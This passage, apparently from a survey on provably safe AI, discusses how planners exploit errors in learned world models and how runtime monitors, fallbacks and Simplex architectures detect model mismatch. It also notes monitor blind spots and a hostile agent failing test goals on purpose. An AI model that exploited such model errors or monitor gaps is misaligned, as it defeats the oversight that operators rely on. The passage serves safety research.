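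Tian and colleagues found the problem in only some of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner they tested. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems solved earlier, but in the other six it failed on at most 8%, including two where it failed on none.

Restricting actions to the range of the training data reduced the share of lost problems in the door task from 52% to 37%. In a task with a robot arm, the share stayed at 16%, because the harmful combinations consisted of ordinary actions. A better remedy was to infer from the predicted states which movements would have produced them, and to penalize plans whose actions didn't match. This raised the final success rate in the door task from 39% to 76%. Some position labels in the model's training data disagreed with the images, and a model retrained on corrected labels did slightly better, reaching 82%.

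Similar errors affect robots that learn inside a simulation. According to *WoVR* (2026), errors in long simulated runs can add up to a success that would not happen in reality, and training then rewards the robot's policy for it. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, explains that a fixed simulator fails most often in the states a changed policy visits. One remedy is to add the new policy's experience to the simulator's training data. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) does the same with the trajectories a planner produces.

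A flawed simulator can still be useful for training. *HaWMPO* (2026) trained robot policies in a learned simulator with a penalty for suspected false predictions. The policies averaged a 63.7% success rate on a benchmark, 15 points above the standard policy. Simulators are also getting more accurate. In *PiL-World* (2026), simulated and real success rates differed by an average of 12 percentage points, compared with 63 for an earlier model, but even 12 points is far too large an error for a safety guarantee.

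The models in these experiments were unaudited neural networks, and nobody had proved anything about the plans. A model that experts have written and checked should contain fewer errors, but the search would still favor any remaining errors that made plans look better.

### Can a model rank every plan correctly?

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that a world model is almost unavoidably exploitable, meaning that it ranks some policy above one that does better in reality. Suppose that policies can vary continuously and that some are better than others, both in the model and in reality. Then the model is exploitable unless it ranks every pair of policies correctly, because a small change to some policy improves the predicted result and worsens the real one. The theorem holds even when the comparison is limited to policies close to the best.

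The paper also bounds how large the error can be. Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1 point, and the largest total variation distance is ε = 0.001. With a planning horizon of about 10 steps, the model's predicted score for each of two policies can differ from the actual score by at most 0.09 points out of a possible 10. With a horizon of 100 steps, the limit is about 9 points out of 100. A horizon ten times as long therefore allows an error about a hundred times as large.

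These results apply to systems with finitely many states and actions. The paper acknowledges that small and rare mistakes in ranking may not matter for safety. For example, a power company would hardly care if its model ranked a slightly less profitable load plan above the best one, as long as neither overheats the wire.

### Hazards outside the records

In the power-line example, the model included extra heat but set its limit too low. A model could also lack a variable altogether. Suppose the wire's joints heat up slowly under a heavy load, and the model leaves out their temperature. Human operators never ran the line above 80% for more than an hour, so the joints stayed cool and the model's error on the old records is close to zero. An AI system then finds that running the line at 89% all night is cheapest. The model's error on this new plan may be close to one.

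More records from the human operators would not reveal the mistake in the world model, because the operators' habits kept the missing variable from affecting outcomes. Those habits may have been a precaution that nobody wrote down.

An AI system can also change the process that the world model describes. Dalrymple and colleagues advise developers to assume it will, because powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations. They mention drivers who become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them. They raise this as a weakness of safety tests, but it applies equally to any world model based on how people drove before.

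Suppose 1,000 households on the power line have electric cars that each draw 7 kW while charging. In the records, at most 100 cars charge at once, which takes 0.7 MW. To use the line more evenly, the AI system offers cheap electricity from 2 a.m. All 1,000 households set a timer, and at 2 a.m. demand jumps to 7 MW. The model correctly described charging under the old prices, but its prediction failed because households changed when they charged in response to the discount.

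Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after a 1976 paper by Robert Lucas. A policy based on an estimated model can fail when people adapt to it. Modelers can try to predict the response, or they can allow for any number of cars from 0 to 1,000 charging at once. The second option is safer, but the AI system then has to keep 7 MW of capacity free even if most people ignore the offer.

### The price of a wider model

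The main defense against all these errors is a sound over-approximation, a model that allows everything the real system can do. Such a model may still rank plans wrongly, so the theorem about exploitable models applies to it too, but it never underestimates a plan's risk. If the verifier passes only plans whose risk in the model is at most 1%, each of them has a real risk of at most 1%, no matter how many plans the AI system searches through.

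The drawback is that fewer plans pass. For the power line, a proof requires 30 + 50x² + w ≤ 90 for every w the model allows.

| Largest w in the model | Highest certified load | Wire temperature at that load if w is really 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110% | 110 °C |
| 10 | 100% | 100 °C |
| 20 | 89% | 90 °C |
| 40 | 63% | 70 °C |
| 60 | 0% | 50 °C |

If w never exceeds 20 in reality, a model with a limit of 20 is sound and allows 89% of the rated load. A modeler who is unsure might choose 40 and lose another quarter of the line's capacity. With a limit of 60, the only certified action is to switch the line off, and if the specification also prohibits blackouts, no plan passes.

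Better knowledge can recover some of the loss. Suppose that sunshine contributes at most 8 degrees to w and still air at most 12. A model that adds the two regardless of the time of day allows full sunshine at midnight. If the modeler rules that out, w is at most 12 at night and the certified load rises to 98%. But this works only where people understand the causes. A new drug with unknown side effects would be rejected under a model that allows every effect nobody has ruled out, and the modelers have no simple fact like the time of sunset to narrow the model.

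There will also be pressure to make the model too narrow. Lowering the limit on w from 20 to 10 increases sales every day, and the mistake shows only on hot days with little wind. So whoever sets the limit should not profit from the higher load.

Nobody can be completely sure that a model is sound. If experts are 95% confident, there is a 5% chance that the model has a gap. A capable search may well find that gap, so operators should not rely on errors being rare. The total risk would then be about 5% plus the risk that the proof permits. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* excludes AI systems that could discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. Even a model that agrees with all known physics might not cover what such a system could do.

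### Does dangerous AI prove that good models are possible?

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that an AI could reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans only if sufficiently accurate world models were possible.

A theorem supports part of this. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals with many steps must have learned a model of its surroundings. They also show how to extract that model by watching the agent's choices. To learn how often a certain action succeeds, an observer gives the agent a choice between two goals:

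- Press button A, and then have at most k successes in the next N attempts.
- Press button B, and then have more than k successes in the next N attempts.

A competent agent presses the button for the likelier outcome. The observer varies k to find where the agent switches buttons. That value of k is close to the typical number of successes, so dividing it by N gives an estimate of the probability.

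If the true probability is P, the error of the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))),

where n is the largest number of subgoals in a goal the agent can handle, and δ limits how far its success rate falls short of the best possible one. An agent that handles longer goals must therefore contain a more accurate model.

The bound is much less helpful for rare events. If P = 0.001, n = 1,001 and δ = 10%, the error can be as large as 0.0015, so the extracted model might put the probability at zero. Guaranteeing an estimate within 10% of the true value would require an agent that can handle goals with about 222,000 subgoals. An imperfect agent need not learn low-probability transitions, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge, but these may be the most important ones for safety.

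The theorem also assumes that the world has finitely many states, that its rules never change, that the agent sees the whole state, and that every state can be reached from every other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state or act partly at random, and shows that a smaller range of goals is enough. The other assumptions remain. Because every state must be reachable from every other, the theorem doesn't cover worlds where harm can be permanent, such as death or extinction.

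The theorem also doesn't cover an agent that knows only one kind of attack. Such an agent doesn't need to predict accurately whether an attack will work if it can try again. With a 10% chance of success per attempt and 50 independent attempts, the probability that at least one succeeds is 99.5%. A safety proof has to show that all 50 fail. Extracting a model from such an agent would also be difficult, because the method relies on the agent trying to achieve the test goals, and a hostile agent could fail on purpose.

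The argument makes it plausible that accurate models exist for the parts of the world that capable AI systems handle reliably. But a safety guarantee requires a model that covers every serious harm, and the argument doesn't show that anyone can build one.

Dickson raises another objection, that if people need superintelligent AI to write the models, the models will arrive too late to protect anyone from it. Ammann replies that much weaker systems can already help experts write models and find gaps in them, as coding assistants help programmers. The rapid progress of AI-written proofs makes Ammann's reply more believable for the mathematical part of the work, though someone would still have to take the measurements.

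## Detecting a wrong model while the system runs

Nobody can be sure in advance that a model covers everything a machine will encounter, but operators can compare the model's predictions with what happens. If an observation contradicts the model, the safety proof no longer applies, and operators can switch to a simpler fallback, such as full braking or the previous control system. This is the standard answer to model error in control engineering, and advocates of provably safe AI propose it for world models too.

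### Deriving a monitor from a proof

An alarm that goes off when a water tank overflows comes too late, but *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) describes how to derive an earlier one from the safety proof. In its example, a controller sets the net flow f into a tank at least once every T seconds and can drain at most 1 liter per second. If the tank contains x liters and has a capacity of m liters, then under the proof the controller may choose any inflow up to (m − x)/T, which at most fills the tank before the next decision.

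The method starts from the claim that the model can get from one measured state to the next. This is true for some pairs of states and false for others, so no theorem prover can prove it in general. Instead, the prover simplifies the claim until only arithmetic on measured values is left. For the tank, with x⁺ as the level after t seconds, the result is

−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/T, x⁺ = x + ft, 0 ≤ t ≤ T, x ≥ 0 and x⁺ ≥ 0.

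A small program, the monitor, can check this formula in every control cycle. As long as the formula holds, the safety proof applies to the real tank. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study on safety rules for self-driving cars, explains that this is because the proof covers every state the model can reach, and the monitor shows that the observed state is one of them.

ModelPlex produces three kinds of monitors:

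| Monitor | What it checks | When it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Controller monitor | The model permits the chosen action | Before the action takes effect |
| Model monitor | The model can explain the latest measurements | After the action |
| Prediction monitor | The action stays safe even if the machine deviates from the model by a stated amount | Before the action takes effect |

If any check fails, a verified fallback takes over. Mitsch and Platzer automatically generated controller monitors for the tank, a cruise control, a robot and a speed-limit system, each in less than 24 seconds. The largest monitor had 163 arithmetic and logical operations.

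In a simulation with a decision every two seconds, the controller monitor blocked an unsafe inflow before it started. Later, an extra 0.05 liters per second entered the tank. The model monitor detected this at the next check, and the fallback drained the tank in time. But the model allows the controller to fill the tank exactly to the brim by the next check. In that case, the extra 0.1 liters that entered over the two seconds would have overflowed before the alarm.

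Mitsch and Platzer (2018) explain in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* that a fallback can replace a bad decision before it takes effect, but a departure from the model shows only in its physical effects, and "there is no way of reverting time and trying something else." A prediction monitor leaves room for such effects. For example, it keeps 0.1 liters of the tank free if the extra inflow is at most 0.05 liters per second.

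Someone still has to supply that limit, and the 2016 paper acknowledges that no guarantee is possible if the real system can differ from the model by any amount. A prediction monitor therefore replaces the assumption that the model is right with the assumption that it is wrong by at most a stated amount during one control cycle. The new assumption is usually easier to defend, because much less can go wrong in two seconds than in the whole life of the tank.

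### Keeping a way back

The fallback also has to take over while it can still keep the system safe. In the Simplex architecture, an advanced controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the machine. A decision module hands control to a simpler, verified baseline controller before the machine enters a state where the baseline could not keep it safe. The braking filter works this way, with full braking as the baseline. The *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* notes that ModelPlex also checks whether the machine behaves as the model allows.

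For complicated machines, it is hard to design a baseline controller and prove it safe. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove this requirement. Their decision module stores a backup plan, which is a list of commands that keeps the machine safe if it carries them out in order and then repeats the last one forever. A car's plan might be to pull over and stop. Each step works as follows:

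1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The baseline controller proposes a plan that begins with this command.
3. The decision module simulates the plan. If there are disturbances, it computes all the states that the plan could lead to.
4. If the plan is safe forever, it replaces the stored one. Otherwise, the module keeps the stored plan.
5. The machine carries out the first command of the stored plan, and the rest becomes the backup for the next step.

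The safety proof is a short induction. The first stored plan is safe, the module replaces it only with another safe plan, and what remains of a safe plan after its first command is still safe. Both controllers can therefore be wrong, or fail to respond in time, without making the system unsafe.

Mehmood and colleagues tested this on simulated F-16s flying toward the center of a circle, with neural networks based on ACAS Xu as the baseline. When the networks alone handled three aircraft, two came within 175 feet of each other. With stored plans and a required distance of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. The networks alone failed again with 15 aircraft, whose combined model has 240 state variables, but the new method kept the aircraft at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

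That leaves a margin of half a foot, so even a small error in the model could have led to a violation of the requirement. Such a violation would not have meant a collision, since even a near mid-air collision means a separation of less than 500 feet. Mehmood and colleagues say that checking plans under uncertainty requires an accurate model, and consider this acceptable because traditional control theory requires one too. Black-Box Simplex protects against bad controllers but needs a separate monitor to detect errors in the model's equations.

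### What a learner should do outside the model

Braking to a stop is safe but ends the trip, so Fulton and Platzer (2018) look for an alternative in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, using a simple model of adaptive cruise control. While observations agree with the model, the learner tries only actions the verified controller permits, so the safety proof covers its experiments. If observations contradict the model, the learner stops optimizing efficiency and tries to learn how to return to states the model describes. They report that the method retains the performance benefits of reinforcement learning.

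Returning to the conditions the model covers is a sensible goal, because the proof applies again there. Until the car gets back, no proof covers what the learner tries. Sometimes returning is impossible. A car on an icy road may be able to reach a dry one, but a car with worn brakes stays outside the model wherever it goes.

The follow-up, *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019), therefore gives the learner several models. Before deployment, engineers modify the original model to reflect common ways it departs from reality, and each modification preserves the safety proof. During operation, the learner determines which model applies. For example, a car could have one model with a braking deceleration of 8 m/s² and another with 4 m/s². At 20 m/s, it would first assume the second model's braking distance of 50 m and switch to 25 m only after its observations ruled out weak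 brakes. The paper also describes how to construct equations and a provably correct controller without a starting model.

The paper calls this a first approach. It handles worn brakes well if someone anticipated them and included a model of them. If none of the models is right, the learner has the same problem as the Bayesian learner whose theories all leave out the battery.

### Checking a neural certificate during operation

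A monitor can also check the certificate instead of the model. Proving a neural certificate for every state takes a lot of computation, and a machine visits only a tiny fraction of those states. With 100 grid points per dimension, covering six state variables takes 10^12 points, but a single path through the same space takes only about 100. The runtime monitor by Henzinger and colleagues, mentioned in the opening section, therefore checks the certificate only in the region the system could soon reach with any permitted control input. The check has to finish before the next measurement, or the warning could come too late.

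The monitor was tested on a simulated satellite that approaches another one and makes a control decision every 0.1 seconds. Of four certificates, a conventional verifier proved two small ones correct in 50 and 253 seconds, found an error in the largest after 6 seconds, and gave no answer about the fourth within two hours. The monitor found violations in the last two. For the largest, it raised a warning in 5 of 323 runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead, and in 181 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, which is fast enough for real use.

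The monitor can give a warning when the satellite is not in danger, because a long lookahead includes many states that the satellite never visits. The monitor also uses the satellite's equations to compute the region it checks. If a thruster pushes harder than its stated maximum, the satellite can leave that region. The method therefore detects bad certificates but is not designed to detect a bad model.

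### What a monitor assumes

The first assumption is that sensors measure the relevant variable. In the example of the overloaded power line, the joints heat up slowly while the wire's temperature matches the model. Without a sensor on the joints, a monitor cannot detect the problem until a joint fails.

The system also has to detect the mismatch early enough to prevent the harm. In the earlier example, the brakes deliver 4 m/s² instead of 8, and the car starts braking 25 m from the obstacle. A tenth of a second later, it is moving at 19.6 m/s instead of the expected 19.2. A good speed sensor detects the mismatch with 23 m left, but the car still hits the obstacle at 14 m/s, because the fallback is full braking, which it is already doing. A short brake test at the start of the trip could have revealed the same problem while the car still had plenty of room to stop.

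The third assumption is that the alarm threshold fits the noise. Suppose the monitor compares predicted and measured speed ten times a second, and sensor noise adds a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s. If the errors are independent, a threshold of 0.15 m/s causes a false alarm every 37 seconds on average, and a threshold of 0.25 m/s causes one about every two days. But if the brakes deliver 7 m/s² instead of 8, each comparison is off by only 0.1 m/s, and a monitor with the higher threshold will usually miss the difference.

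Small errors are easier to detect if the monitor keeps a history. Mitsch and Platzer's 2018 paper considers an aircraft that measures another aircraft's constant speed with an error of at most 0.1. Two readings can then differ by up to 0.2, so a monitor that compares only neighboring readings would accept 0.5, 0.6 and 0.75. A monitor with a history tracks which true speeds remain possible. The first two readings limit the speed to between 0.5 and 0.6, but the third is possible only if the speed is at least 0.65, so the monitor raises an alarm. This works only if the sensor's error is at most 0.1, which the paper assumes.

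Finally, the fallback has to be safe in the real world as well as in the model. The first backup plan for the simulated F-16s is to fly in circles forever. Mehmood and colleagues explain that circling gives people time to intervene, but the planes can circle forever only in a model that ignores fuel consumption. Designers often prove the fallback safe using the same model they used for the main controller, and the alarm has just shown that this model is wrong. So the fallback should depend on as few of the model's assumptions as possible.

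### Short horizons and failed predictions

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes similar safeguards for advanced AI. A monitor compares observations with the world model and, if they disagree, disables the AI or switches to a trusted backup. When each proof covers only a short period, as in the previous section, the system also shuts down or enters a safe mode if the verifier does not approve the next period in time. Shorter periods make the proofs easier but give the verifier less time to find them.

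A proof about a short period can be correct but useless if, for example, a car hasn't crashed by the end of the period but can no longer stop in time. Each proof therefore has to show that the period ends in a state from which the fallback can keep the system safe. Ammann recommends Black-Box Simplex for this purpose, because the verifier then has to check only about two steps ahead while the advanced AI is in control. But the backup plan still has to be safe forever, so the world model has to be right about the plan's long-term effects.

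Advocates also give the example of a chess program whose world model is a neural network that has learned the rules. Tests can estimate how often this network is wrong. A verifier then proves that, under the learned rules, the program can't lose within a certain number of moves. If the network ever mispredicts the result of a move, the program shuts down or switches to a safe mode.

Chess suits monitoring unusually well because the whole board is visible and every move can be checked against the model. But suppose the network has not learned en passant, a rare way to capture a pawn that has just advanced two squares. The program advances its pawn two squares, the opponent captures it en passant, and the monitor immediately raises an alarm. A backup program that knows the rule can play on, but it is one pawn down. The monitor prevents the error from happening again, which is enough only if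 the system can survive the first occurrence.

A world model that predicts probabilities rarely fails so clearly. Suppose it puts the risk of an accident at 1 in 10,000 per task, when the true risk is 1 in 1,000. One accident in the first 1,000 tasks would be only weak evidence against the model, since the model predicts a 10% chance of at least one. A second accident in those tasks would make the evidence strong, because the model predicts only a 0.5% chance of two or more. A monitor designed to raise few false alarms would therefore not raise an alarm until the second accident.

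Learned world models may also lack the information a monitor needs. Zou (2026) writes in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that designers typically leave out operating assumptions and limits on uncertainty. A car's model might predict the next few seconds of traffic well but contain no information about how much fog makes its predictions unreliable. Someone has to determine that limit separately before a monitor can check whether the fog exceeds it.

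### A power grid, a software agent and medical advice

How well these proposals work depends on how soon errors show and whether anyone can undo their effects.

Errors in a power grid model can show up quickly. The model of the power line in the previous section allows for 10 degrees of extra heat, but the true figure can reach 20. At 95% of the rated load, the model predicts at most 85 °C. If a thermometer reads higher, the model is wrong, and the wire is still about 5 degrees below its 90 °C limit. If the wire warms by one degree a minute, operators have about five minutes to reduce the load to 63%, which is safe even with 40 degrees of extra heat. At 100% load, the model predicts up to 90 °C, so the alarm would come only when the wire exceeds its limit. The monitor therefore warns operators in time only if the AI leaves some capacity unused.

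The fallback needs testing too. Reducing the load on one line usually shifts power to others, but on a hot, windless day those lines have the same problem. Operators may then have to disconnect some customers. Still, they can measure the important quantities, practice the fallback and choose a margin, so most of the argument about controllers applies here.

A software agent can have an advantage over any physical machine. Mitsch and Platzer note that in pure software it may be enough to monitor the safety property itself and suspend the program after a violation. If an agent edits a copy of a database, operators can compare the result with the prediction and discard the copy if the two differ. The alarm can come after the damage and still be in time, as long as nobody has used the copy. Re-verification also suits this setup, because the verifier can check each batch of changes before it goes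 live.

Restoring a backup cannot undo effects outside the system. It cannot recall an email, and a bank may not be able to reverse a payment. The mismatch also has to appear while the backup still exists. Suppose a company keeps backups for 30 days, and an agent deletes records that its world model classifies as unused. If only a tax report that runs three months later needs those records, the mistake will appear about two months after the last backup containing them is gone. Keeping backups longer would help in this case. Emails and payments need approval before the agent acts, and that approval relies on the world model being right.

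Advice whose harm appears months later is the hardest case. Suppose an AI recommends a diet that damages the liver after six months, and the world model leaves out this effect. A verifier that renews its approval every week can prove each time that the diet will harm nobody within a week of starting it, and observations will be consistent with this. If 1,000 people start the diet each week, 26,000 will have started before the first one falls ill. Shutting down the AI then prevents new cases but doesn't heal anyone. The proof would have to cover at least six months. To show that patients can still recover, it would also need a correct model of the liver damage, which the world model leaves out.

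Doctors can shorten the delay by testing for early signs, such as raised liver enzymes, but they have to know which organ to watch. They can also begin with 100 patients and wait six months before anyone else follows the advice. This limits the harm to those 100 even if the world model is completely wrong. But a harm as rare as the fatal drug reaction described earlier would probably not appear in a group this small, and the advice would then go to everyone.
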